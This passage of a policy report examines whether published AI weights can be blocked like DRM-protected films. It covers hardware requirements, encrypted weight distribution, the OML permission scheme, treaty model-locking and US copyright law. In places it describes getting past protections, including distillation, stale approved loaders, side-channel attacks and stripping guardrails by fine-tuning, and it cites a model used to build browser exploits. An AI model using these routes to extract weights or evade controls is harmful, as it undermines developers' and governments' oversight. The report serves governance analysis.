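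Other matrix arithmetic creates a similar problem. Scientists use GPUs to model the climate and the movement of molecules, and those calculations involve no AI model to certify. If chips ran unapproved arithmetic whenever their owners described it as a simulation, the block would depend on the owners telling the truth. If chips ran only approved programs, scientists would need permission for each new one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats non-AI work as needing separate arrangements. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign commonly used simulations, which would help scientists run a standard weather model but not a new one.

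An allowlist would have smaller drawbacks if it applied to only some chips. A phone maker that installs one assistant can reasonably block all others, since customers can still run other models elsewhere. A cloud company could offer cheap chips that run only popular approved models. Both arrangements resemble a licensed film player, which some people choose for convenience. The drawbacks would be much greater if a government required the same restriction on every powerful chip, including those people bought to write and run new programs.

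Whoever keeps the list would also gain considerable power. Petrie and colleagues warn that whoever sets the rules could easily control what people do with their chips, and suggest requiring several major governments to approve each rule. This would make it harder for one country to ban a competitor's models on the pretext of safety, but it would also delay blocking a model that only some of the governments considered dangerous.

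### Chips already sold

A new chip design doesn't change the chips that people already own. Nvidia's mining limiter applied to the RTX 3060 and other cards made after it, while older cards still mined at full speed. If manufacturers built a check for R1 into their next generation of chips, older chips would still run the model.

Petrie and Aarne compare several ways to add controls. Building them into the chip gives the best security, but it takes years and can't help with existing hardware. Manufacturers could instead make parts that fit machines already in use, such as a replacement for the network card that connects a GPU to others. Someone would have to install the part in every machine and stop the owner from removing it. This might be possible in a data centre that inspectors can visit, but it is hardly realistic for computers in homes and offices.

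Updates to firmware or software are faster. Many GPUs accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so Nvidia could write a version that included a check. But owners would have to install it, and a chip sold without an expiring licence has no built-in mechanism that stops it from working if they don't. Software with hardware attestation can prove to an inspector which programs a machine has run, but, as Petrie and Aarne observe, it can't stop the owner from running different software.

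They estimate that leading manufacturers would need one to four years to add built-in controls to their designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development. The whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the new chips to become widespread. By that estimate, if work started in January 2027, the new chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

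Cloud companies can act sooner, because they already decide what runs on their machines. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to govern AI at the point of use and finds that fifteen have a technical basis in commercial service today. These ratings cover major commercial providers, and Ansari treats models that people run on their own hardware as a gap. Ansari also finds no mechanism adequate against a state that runs models itself.

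Even the longer estimates may be too short for blocking R1. Petrie and Aarne calculated how long older chips would remain useful for developing the most advanced models, which need more computing power with each generation. R1 needs no more computing power than it did in January 2025, so a chip that is obsolete for frontier development can keep running R1 until the hardware fails.

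## How much hardware a published model needs

A block on running a published model only has to cover the machines that can run it fast enough to be useful, and the larger the model, the fewer of those there are. Any computer that can multiply and add can in principle run R1, so a complete block would have to cover nearly every phone, laptop and server in the world. But most of them don't have enough memory for R1, and a machine that keeps fetching weights from its disk can take several seconds to produce each token.

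### Memory and speed

The memory that a model's weights take up depends on how many there are and how many bits each one has:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

DeepSeek published R1 at eight bits per weight, so its 671 billion weights need 671 gigabytes of memory. Quantizing them to four bits cuts this to about 336 gigabytes. The computer also needs memory for its operating system and for intermediate results from earlier tokens, which accumulate as a conversation gets longer.

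Speed usually depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes that a processor can read from memory each second. To produce a token, the processor must read every weight the model uses for that token. For a single user, the reading generally takes longer than the arithmetic, which gives an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

At four bits each, the 37 billion weights that R1 uses for each token take up 18.5 gigabytes. A computer that could hold all of R1 and read 100 gigabytes a second would produce at most 5.4 tokens a second, about as fast as people read.

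### Why unused weights still take up memory

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published a much larger model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model page lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which the model uses 104 billion (3.7%) for each token. Like R1, K3 has many alternative blocks, called experts, in nearly every layer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* lists 896 experts in each of these layers, of which 16 work on each token.

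A computer can't save memory by loading only the 3.7%, because the next token may need different experts, and the model selects them only when the computation reaches each layer. The chance that a particular expert goes unused for one token is 880/896, or 98.2%. If the model selected experts evenly and independently, the chance of one going unused for a whole 500-token answer would be about 0.01%, which is an average of only 0.1 unused experts out of the 896 in a layer. Real models select less evenly, but nobody can tell in advance which experts an answer will need.

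The computer could keep the experts on its disk and fetch them as needed. At four bits each, 104 billion weights take up 52 gigabytes. If the disk delivered five gigabytes a second and the computer fetched all 52 from it, each token would take 10.4 seconds and a 500-token answer nearly an hour and a half. Models like K3 also generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, and 50,000 tokens of reasoning would take six days at that speed.

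### Three models on three computers

EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the Korean company LG published in July 2025, is a small model by comparison. It has 32 billion weights and uses all of them for every token. The table compares it with R1 and K3 on three imaginary computers, with round numbers for their specifications:

- a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, which it reads at 100 gigabytes a second
- a workstation with 512 gigabytes, read at 800 gigabytes a second
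- a server whose GPUs have 2,000 gigabytes between them, read at a combined 40,000 gigabytes a second

The last three columns give the highest possible number of tokens per second for one user, with four-bit weights.

| Model | Memory for weights | Read per token | Laptop | Workstation | Server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 16 GB | 16 GB | 6 | 50 | 2,500 |
| R1 | 336 GB | 18.5 GB | Doesn't fit | 43 | 2,200 |
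| Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | 52 GB | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | 770 |

Actual speeds would be lower, especially on the server, because its GPUs have to exchange results with one another.

R1 has 21 times as many weights as EXAONE but runs almost as fast on the workstation, because it reads only slightly more data for each token. The main requirement for running R1 is enough memory to hold it.

Whether a model fits in memory can depend on quantization. The workstation has too little memory for R1 at eight bits per weight but plenty at four. Mistral Large 4 (Stanciuc, October 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*) would need 500 gigabytes at four bits, leaving the workstation only 12 gigabytes for everything else.

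K3 has less room to shrink. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tests AI hardware, notes that Moonshot trained K3 to work with four-bit weights, so the download is already the smaller version. Cutting the weights to two bits would halve the memory again but round them much more coarsely.

### Where scarce hardware helps a block

Playing a two-hour film that fills a 25-gigabyte Blu-ray disc requires about 3.5 megabytes of data a second, which almost any device can manage. Running K3 at ten tokens a second requires 520 gigabytes a second, about 150,000 times as much. A model like K3 is therefore easier to block than a film, because nobody can run it at a useful speed on a cheap media player.

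Removing every check from a laptop won't give it the extra 1.4 terabytes of memory it needs, just as removing every check from a media player won't give it a missing content key.

Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips for AI work), according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 in *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026). In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (2026), the Chinese writer 快刀青衣 estimated that 64 top accelerators would cost about 17 million yuan, or more than $2 million. At full load they would draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary home's electricity supply can deliver.

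爱范儿 also worked out what it would take to run K3 on Mac minis, small desktop computers that many enthusiasts use for AI. The 2024 model has at most 64 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the roughly 1.56-terabyte download would take 25 machines. (The download is larger than the formula's 1.4 terabytes partly because the four-bit format adds a scaling factor for each small group of weights.) Even then, K3 might be too slow to use, because Mac minis lack the fast connections that link GPUs in a data centre.

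Most people who ran "DeepSeek" on a single Mac mini in 2025 were running smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Moonshot didn't release a similar set of small models with K3.

K3 can, however, run on fewer than the recommended 64 accelerators. Spread evenly across all 64, the download would take up about 24 gigabytes on each, so 16 accelerators with 100 gigabytes of memory each could hold it. The rest provide speed and space for many users' conversations, which matter to a company selling access but much less to someone running K3 alone. An estimate of how many organisations could run K3 would therefore be too low if it were based on the official recommendation.

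Suitable chips are also hard to get. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that demand for AI chips continues to exceed supply. Only a few companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put that memory at 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. In *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, Martindale (2026) named memory makers as the big winners, regardless of how the model fared.

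A government that wanted to limit the use of K3 could therefore focus on a fairly small number of chip makers, memory makers and data centres. It couldn't do the same for EXAONE, which would run on a laptop. Making accelerators scarcer would also raise their price for hospitals and universities.

### Renting a share of a server

Few people who use K3 need to own 64 accelerators. Once a server has read a block of weights, it can apply them to many users' tokens before reading the next block. Sharing each read this way makes large models much cheaper to rent than to run for one user.

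Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, according to 快刀青衣. At that price, a 500-token answer costs less than a cent, plus a smaller charge for the question. Other companies can offer the same service because the weights are public. 智东西's *Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数砸向全球，硅谷巨头看傻了* (2026), a Chinese news report, names Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks among those that supported K3 from its release day.

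Even a demanding and potentially harmful task can cost far less than a server. A study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Users had not yet received the fixes. An attacker with that budget could not buy the hardware for K3 but could rent a great deal of computing.

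Because the hardware is scarce, users tend to rent it from cloud companies, which a government can regulate and which can refuse customers. The block fails if even one company with enough accelerators, perhaps in another country, accepts the customers that others refuse.

### Chips from several makers

Controlling Nvidia's chips alone would not be enough to block K3. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Huawei announced support for running the model on its Ascend 950 chips and Atlas A3 systems, 智东西 reports. Another Chinese company, 趋境科技, adapted K3 to a large system of Huawei's older 910C chips and published its work. The United States has no direct way to make Huawei, a Chinese company, build a check for K3 into its chips.

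Moonshot AI describes a programming exercise in which K3 and several competing models had up to 24 hours to write faster kernels for an Nvidia H200 and another vendor's chip. Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* infers from these tests that K3 can run on more than Nvidia's hardware. This is weak evidence, because the exercise measured how well the models could program the chips and didn't require K3 to run on either. The exercise does suggest that a capable model could help people move software to unfamiliar hardware, which would make it harder to restrict a model to one maker's chips.

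Huawei's total computing capacity is still small. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. This matters greatly for training the most advanced models or serving hundreds of millions of people, but much less for running K3, which needs a tiny part of such a site.

Despite the global shortage, the world already has enough AI accelerators for thousands of organisations to run K3. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of one type, the Google-designed TPU. That is enough for 12,500 systems of 64 chips, the size Moonshot recommends.

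### The falling cost of a given ability

The hardware K3 needs will stay much the same, but newer models can often match an older model's performance with less computing. Epoch AI measured this by finding the cheapest way to reach a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) found that the cost had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost falls about 13-fold each year, to roughly 8% (0.53⁴) of what it was.

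One of the tests was GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that scoring 75% with OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question.

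*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline, with costs falling 5- to 10-fold each year, partly because of better hardware. Even at the 5-fold rate, a $1,000 task would cost $40 after two years.

These are prices for using a model, including models such as GPT-5.6 Luna whose weights OpenAI keeps private. A low price for renting such a model doesn't mean that anyone can run an equally good one at home. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, treats the trend as a reason to worry less about open-weight models, because the leading developers' own models are becoming cheaper at any given level of performance. His argument makes sense for a customer choosing an office assistant, but not for someone who wants an ability that those developers refuse to provide.

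### When the ability reaches a home computer

How well a block works depends more on how soon comparable models can run on hardware people own than on the price of renting hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on a single gaming GPU, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 (then under $2,500), matched the most advanced models from 6 to 12 months earlier. This is Epoch AI's latest estimate for consumer hardware.

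In the scores behind the estimate, some models roughly matched much larger ones within a year. OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% seven months later. GPT-4, to which Epoch AI attributes about 1.8 trillion weights, scored 31% in June 2023. Ten months later, Microsoft's Phi 3 Medium scored 33% with 14 billion weights, less than 1% as many as GPT-4.

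A small model can match a larger one on a test without being as good in general. On LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one, GPT-4 had a rating of 1,275 and Phi 3 Medium had 1,201. But Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion weights, reached 1,286 in June 2024, so GPT-4's lead over small models lasted about a year even on this measure. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so small models could take somewhat longer to catch up in everyday use.

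Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size also trailed the best private models, by an average of four months since January 2026. Subtracting this from the 6 to 12 months for models that run on a gaming GPU leaves a gap of two to eight months. During that gap, an ability is available in published weights, but only to people with access to a server.

That is a rough estimate, because the two lags come from different years and different measures. The gap may have widened, since the largest open-weight models have grown from R1's size to more than four times that. It may also differ between abilities. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI puts the lag between private and open-weight models at six to seven months, but has no figure for how much longer it takes models that run on a gaming GPU to catch up.

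### How long a shortage can replace a key

Scarce hardware provides no protection for a model the size of EXAONE, because suitable computers are already in homes and offices. A shortage would keep R1 from casual users, but a determined company or well-off enthusiast could still buy a machine with enough memory for a quantized copy.

K3 and its successor, K3.1 Pro, could remain too large for home computers for years. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists the successor at 2.8 trillion weights, the same as K3. Even if laptop memory doubled every two years, it would take about eleven years to grow from 32 gigabytes to the 1.4 terabytes that K3's weights need. During that time, control over accelerators and cloud companies could substantially reduce the number of people able to run K3, but it could not stop states or large companies.

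The shorter period matters more to a government worried about what K3 can do. If small models catch up at the pace Epoch AI measured, a gaming GPU will be able to run a model with most of K3's abilities long before it has enough memory to run K3 itself. The shortage would then have gained the government only months, unless it could also stop developers from publishing those smaller models.

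## Weights that stay encrypted until they reach the device

A hardware shortage can limit who runs a model, as a key would, but only temporarily. A developer that hasn't published its weights can still use an encryption key. It can send customers an encrypted copy and release the key only to machines it has approved, as a studio does with a film. The argument's second premise, that nothing is left to withhold, doesn't apply to such a model.

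### From the developer to the chip

Systems of this kind use confidential computing, which means processing data inside a trusted execution environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run a model this way. (Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular.) The process has four steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key-management service, which releases it only under conditions the developer sets. The encrypted file can then sit in ordinary cloud storage.
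2. The customer's machine starts a loader program inside its trusted execution environment. The hardware hashes the loader and the software beneath it, then signs the hashes. This attestation also contains a temporary public key, whose private half stays inside the environment.
3. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved software. If they match, it encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
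4. The loader recovers the model's key, decrypts the weights inside the environment and runs the model.

Anyone who intercepts the service's reply can't use it on another machine. Windows Media protected its licences the same way. If the customer alters the loader to save the decrypted weights to disk, the loader's hash changes and the service withholds the key. The service can therefore enforce the rule against saving the weights, whereas a check added to a program for running R1 can't be enforced this way because R1's weights aren't encrypted.

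The loader contains no secrets, so its source code can be public. Customers can then confirm that it doesn't leak their questions, and the developer can confirm that it doesn't leak the weights. The contracts for film players practically rule out publishing the players' source code.

Large models also need GPUs, so the protection has to cover those too. Recent Nvidia GPUs have their own trusted execution environments and encrypt the data that travels between the GPU and the main processor. This slows inference only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that, after some tuning, confidential inference ran almost as fast as ordinary inference.

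The GPU needs the decrypted weights to do the multiplications. It is possible to compute on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered the technique too slow for models of this size. Sources disagree about when the weights are decrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes them as encrypted even in the GPU's memory, whereas *CloakLM* (2026) reports that they are unencrypted there, with controls on which programs may read them. *CloakLM* explains that if the weights were encrypted in memory, the GPU would have to decrypt them every time it read them. For R1 at four bits per weight, that would mean decrypting 18.5 gigabytes for every token.

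### Gemini on a customer's premises

Google offers its closed Gemini models to organisations that want to keep their data in their own buildings. It released the product as a public preview on 3 September 2025 (Google, 2025). The customer buys a particular Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and two terabytes of memory, and gives Google the server's identification numbers. A Google technician then visits to install the software.

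Google lists one supported model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It runs in confidential virtual machines, which are simulated computers whose memory the rest of the server can't read. The server needs a constant internet connection so that Google can keep checking its attestation. If the connection is down for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. The customer owns and maintains the server. Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, updated in June 2026, says Google manages the software and the product won't run on any other hardware configuration.

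In *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, Sambi (2026) announced previews of newer Gemini Flash models for customers' servers with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Google also has a version with no outside connection, which runs on hardware that Google supplies. The connected version resembles a streaming service, which can refuse the next licence, while the disconnected one is closer to a Blu-ray player because Google can't rely on regular online checks.

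Nvidia publishes a general design for other developers that want to sell closed models this way. In its *Architecture Summary*, the model stays encrypted until the hardware and software pass attestation, and the customer's staff can run the service but cannot read the weights.

These products show that encrypted distribution is practical. They provide little evidence of how well it would resist a determined thief, because the customers have signed contracts and most have far more to gain from using the model than from stealing it.

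### The parts of DRM and their counterparts

| Film DRM | Encrypted weights |
|---|---|
| Studio | Developer |
| Encrypted film | Encrypted weights |
| Content key | Key that decrypts the weights |
| Licence server | Key-management service |
| Licensed player with secret device keys | Approved server with a secret signing key |
| Black box that decrypts the film | Trusted execution environment |
| Revoking a player | Removing a machine or loader from the approved list |
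| Recording the screen | Training another model on the answers |
| Clear copy on a file-sharing network | Leaked weights |

Revocation can work better for models than for Blu-ray discs. A disc already sold carries its old key block forever, but a server that must request the model's key each time it starts can lose access to weights it already has. The developer still has to keep the list of approved loaders up to date. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could use a faulty old loader left on the list to get at the weights.

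The device is the weak point in both cases. Researchers have broken the protections of several commercial trusted execution environments. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks and side channels (clues such as timing or power use) from what its design protects against. That is a serious gap when the server is in the customer's own building. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubted that existing AI chips were secure enough against well-resourced states.

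Security specialists regard the work as unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranks the field's most important tasks, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts. Confidential computing for weights and other key components is fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights is eighth.

### Copying a model through its answers

However well the hardware protects the weights, the customer still receives the model's answers. The customer can save them and use them to train a student model, a process called distillation, much as a viewer can point a camera at the screen to copy a film. Trusted execution environments therefore help prevent extraction of the weights but not distillation, although *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists them as a defence against both.

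A developer has better protection against copying than a film studio has. Recording a film takes about two hours and captures nearly all of it. Copying a model from its answers takes many questions and enough computing power to train a second model, which learns only the behaviour that the answers reveal. But someone who wants a single dangerous ability can limit their questions to that ability.

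Encrypted distribution could make distillation harder to detect. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can look for customers who ask suspiciously many questions. This is harder when the model runs on the customer's premises. Nvidia's design prevents the developer from seeing the customer's records, because the customer wants privacy too.

### OML, a model that needs its owner's permission

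*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) sets the more ambitious goal of a model that people can download and run on their own machines, but that gives good answers only with its owner's permission. The name stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal, where "loyal" means that the model enforces its owner's rules.

Suppose M is the original model and M′ the protected version. To ask a question x, the user first sends the owner h(x), which could be a hash of the question. If the owner approves, it combines h(x) with a secret key to produce a permission token p, and the user runs M′ on x and p together. With d as a measure of how far apart two answers are, M′ should meet three conditions:

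- With a valid token, d(M′(x, p), M(x)) ≤ ε₁, so the answer is almost as good as the original model's.
- With an invalid token, d(M′(x, p), M(x)) > ε₂, where ε₂ is larger than ε₁, so the answer is noticeably worse.
- M′ takes at most 1 + ε₃ times as much computing as M.

Each token works for one question. Sending the owner only a hash of the question keeps the question private but weakens the owner's control, because the owner can't tell a dangerous question from a harmless one. The owner can refuse particular customers or ask to see the questions.

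The simplest way to build M′ would be to put a check in front of M that returns nothing if the token is invalid. Cheng and colleagues explain that this fails because the user has the whole model and can remove the check, leaving M. Software companies had the same problem in the 1980s with programs that only checked for a dongle. The researchers therefore want to build the check so deeply into the model's calculations that removing it would take as many resources as training the model again.

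*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) describes an earlier method, HPNN, in which developers train a model to run correctly only on a chip with the right secret key. The paper also proposes locks that rely on features of the chip, such as its clock or how it rounds numbers, instead of a stored key.

Cheng and colleagues prove three theorems about what OML can achieve. The first is that no version of OML is perfectly secure against someone who has unlimited computing power and can ask unlimited permitted questions, because the answers alone would eventually reveal how the model behaves.

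The second theorem is more encouraging. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two programs with identical behaviour a scrambled version came from. If this is possible for the kind of model in question, and nobody can forge tokens, a secure OML exists. The researchers treat this as an ideal and look for practical substitutes.

The third theorem concerns copying through answers. Under its assumptions, a copier can learn to imitate the model once the number of permitted answers, N, reaches

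N ≥ C(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d measures how complex the family of possible models is (not the distance used above), ε is the error the copier will accept, δ is the chance of failing, and C is a constant. Halving the acceptable error quadruples the number of answers needed. The owner must therefore limit how many answers it permits, although selling answers is the purpose of the scheme. A separate limit for each customer would not be enough if customers pooled their answers. The theorem doesn't give a value for C, so an owner can't use it to calculate a safe limit for a real model.

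The paper compares several ways to build OML. Scrambling the software barely slows the model but has no proof of security. Computing on encrypted weights has strong mathematical guarantees but makes the model 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, so a one-minute answer would take between 17 hours and 69 days. The researchers dismissed trusted execution environments for models with billions of weights because they thought suitable commercial GPUs weren't available. Nvidia's confidential GPUs and Google's product have since made that objection outdated.

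OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, detects unreported use of a model but doesn't block it. The owner fine-tunes the model to give secret responses to secret prompts, then releases the weights. A company that wants to offer the model to the public signs a licence, deposits money as collateral and promises to report every use. Inspectors posing as customers send the company the secret prompts. If the model gives the secret response to a prompt that the company hasn't reported, the company loses its deposit. The researchers call this "next-day security".

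If a company hides a fraction α of its use, the chance of catching it with n independent test prompts is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. With 10% hidden and 50 prompts, the chance is 99.5%. The researchers fitted about 1,000 secret prompts into a model with 7 billion weights while keeping its accuracy near the original level, and at least half of the prompts generally survived ordinary fine-tuning.

This could work well against companies that sell access openly, since inspectors can reach them and they have deposits to lose. Someone who runs the weights at home has signed no agreement, and no inspector can send test prompts to that computer. OML 1.0 therefore leaves the owner with published weights and a way to catch some unlicensed sellers. The version that would prevent unauthorised use is still a research goal and, according to the paper, will probably take years of work.

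### Model locking in treaty proposals

Governments could also use encryption to stop a developer from publishing a model without permission. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls this model locking. AI chips would encrypt weights before exporting them, so researchers could train and test a model on those chips but not run it elsewhere. An oversight body, perhaps a regulator or a treaty organisation, would hold the keys and assess the model before allowing its release. Several governments could each hold part of a key, so that none could approve a release alone.

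Unlike DRM, in which the seller locks out the customer, this scheme has the oversight body lock out the developer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a similar arrangement for the most dangerous models, in which even the developer might never see the unencrypted weights.

The proposal describes model locking as "a tool to delay or gate deployment", and locking doesn't stop the developer from misusing the model inside its own data centre. It also requires new or modified chips, which the proposal estimates are one to five years away, and a rule that developers use them for risky training. A developer that trained on ordinary chips would have unlocked weights from the start. If the oversight body let the developer publish an unencrypted copy, it would lose control of the model on publication, but if it released the key only to approved chips, it could still refuse other chips later.

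Scher and Thiergart consider other ways for governments to know where a model is running. One is to encrypt the weights for particular chips, though they point out that those chips may not be secure enough. They also speculate about keeping a small part of the model, such as one layer, in a monitored data centre. Everyone could have the other layers, but each token would require a call to the data centre. At 50 milliseconds a call, a 500-token answer would take 25 seconds longer. This would keep the full model out of users' hands unless someone reproduced the missing layer. Someone may well be able to, since Zhu and colleagues trained working replacements for single layers of a Llama model.

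Scher and Thiergart think the most promising option is a simpler one, keeping all the weights in a few closely monitored data centres. Customers could still ask the model questions, but they would never receive a copy of the weights, encrypted or not.

### Muffett's case against guarding weights

RAND, an American research institute, has recommended that developers centralise their weights, let fewer people use them and adopt confidential computing. Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, replies that this is sound security advice but is useless for something as big as a frontier model. He cites failed attempts to control cryptography, copied music and films, and above all the source code of AT&T's Unix operating system.

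AT&T licensed the Unix code to universities under strict terms, but people largely ignored them and copied and hoarded the code for years. By about 1995, Linux, a free system with public code, had become a credible replacement, and most commercial versions of Unix later died out. Muffett sees the same thing happening to AI. He points out that less than two years after an early report of a technology company's private model leaking, people were running a model with 671 billion weights on $1,500 PCs.

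The examples of leaks are weaker evidence than they look, because none of them involved weights that stay encrypted outside approved hardware. AT&T gave universities code they could read, and record companies sold unencrypted CDs. The model in the early report was Meta's first Llama, which leaked in March 2023 after Meta had shared readable weights with outside researchers. DeepSeek published its model with 671 billion weights on purpose. Films on DVD and Blu-ray are a better test, and they support Muffett, because people broke the encryption on both. But those keys were in millions of cheap players, while a closed model might run on a few hundred expensive servers.

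His point about Linux is harder to answer. Linux's programmers didn't need a leak from AT&T, because they wrote their own code. Likewise, a developer could guard its weights perfectly, and another company could still publish a model that does the same things. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by about four months, so secrecy protects an ability for only about that long unless other developers hold back too.

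Whether those months are worth the effort depends on the aim. Muffett writes mainly about technological leadership, which he thinks goes to whoever shares most widely and innovates fastest. A government worried about misuse may value a short delay more. If a new model is good at finding security holes, four months gives software companies time to use it first and fix the holes they find. The delay achieves little if nobody uses it to prepare, and it only postpones a danger that has no quick remedy.

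### Why a leak is permanent

A thief who extracts the decrypted weights from one approved server has an unencrypted copy, just as if the developer had published the weights. The developer can revoke the server, replace its keys and encrypt its next model, but none of this affects the stolen copy.

Every extra site therefore adds risk for all the others. If, for illustration, each server had an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, a hundred servers would have a 63% chance of at least one leak. For this reason, a developer might sell encrypted copies of an ordinary model but keep a dangerous one in its own data centres.

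Weights can also leak from places other than a customer's server. The developer may have unencrypted copies left over from training, and an administrator of the key service could approve the wrong machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves can store an encrypted copy until they obtain the key or someone finds a way to break the encryption, and the developer can't recall that copy.

After a leak, a government that wanted to stop people from using the model would have to restrict the chips that could run it. Scher and Thiergart think this would be very difficult even for a model that needs more than 64 advanced chips, and probably infeasible for one that runs on consumer hardware.

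## What law and partial enforcement can do after publication

Film studios have always relied on law as well as encryption. In 1998, the US Congress made it illegal to break the technical locks on copyrighted works, so a studio whose encryption fails can still sue whoever distributes the tool that broke it. A government has no key to withhold for R1, and the 1998 law is no substitute, because it protects technical locks and DeepSeek published R1 without one.

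### What section 1201 protects

The relevant law is section 1201 of the US copyright code. The U.S. Copyright Office's slides, *Section 1201 of Title 17*, distinguish access controls, which keep people from opening a work without permission, from copy controls, which limit what they can do with it afterwards. The law bans getting past an access control, as well as making or selling tools to do so. For copy controls, it bans only making or selling the tools.

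Someone who decrypts a Blu-ray disc without permission therefore breaks the law even if she never shares the film. The law has exceptions for police investigations, encryption research and security testing, and the Librarian of Congress can grant others every three years.

The law, as published on the U.S. Copyright Office's website, defines an access control as a measure that "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, before anyone can get access to the work. Copyright must also protect the work itself. An encrypted film easily meets this definition because the content key is the information, the studio authorises its use, and copyright clearly covers films.

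R1 has no such measure, because anyone can download the files and read every weight. In their law-review article *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) conclude that the access rules are unlikely to apply to openly shared weights, since nobody has to bypass anything to obtain them.

A developer might argue that a model's guardrails, meaning its training to refuse harmful requests, are a kind of lock. Henderson and Lemley doubt this argument would succeed, partly because users sometimes get past guardrails by accident. In 2024, the Copyright Office said that bypassing guardrails, or fine-tuning a model in a way that avoids them, is not circumvention under section 1201. Henderson and Lemley also think it would be a stretch to call removing guardrails from downloaded weights "hacking" under US computer-crime law, because the developer has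 already given the user the entire model.

If a government instead ordered chip makers to build in a check for R1, Section 1201 probably wouldn't protect that check either. The law defines circumvention as getting past a measure without the copyright owner's authority, and DeepSeek has given everyone permission to run R1. Tampering with the chip's firmware might still be illegal, because firmware is a copyrighted program that can have its own lock. But a government that wanted a clear ban on removing the check would need to pass one.

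Blocking computation on public weights would also need a new law to make manufacturers install the check. Section 1201 does not require makers of computers or electronics to design their products to respond to any particular protection measure, with one exception for analog video recorders. From 2000, new VHS recorders had to respond to a signal that spoils copies of protected tapes. The exception didn't cover professional or second-hand recorders, and it barred sellers from using the signal to stop people recording ordinary free broadcasts. A legislature can therefore require machines to block copying, as the FCC tried to do with the broadcast flag, and can limit what sellers may block.

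### Whether anyone owns the weights

Henderson and Lemley give two main reasons why copyright may not protect weights. First, US copyright requires a human author. Developers choose the training data and methods, but the training process sets the individual numbers. Second, copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are close to being a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

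A developer could reply that compiled software is also a list of numbers that people can't read, yet copying it is infringement. Henderson and Lemley answer that compiled software comes from code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. They are also sceptical of treating weights as a compilation of the training data, because gathering everything available on the internet involves little creative selection.

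No court had settled the question when they wrote, but the requirement of a human author has since become firmer. According to Ham, a legal blogger, the Supreme Court declined on 2 March 2026 to review a ruling that a work made by a machine alone has no copyright. That ruling didn't concern weights, and a developer could still argue that its engineers contributed enough to count as authors.

Europe has a separate database right, which the United States lacks. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* discusses whether that right might cover weights, after describing similar obstacles to copyright protection. A developer with a database right could object to unauthorised copying, but enforcement would depend on the developer choosing to do so.

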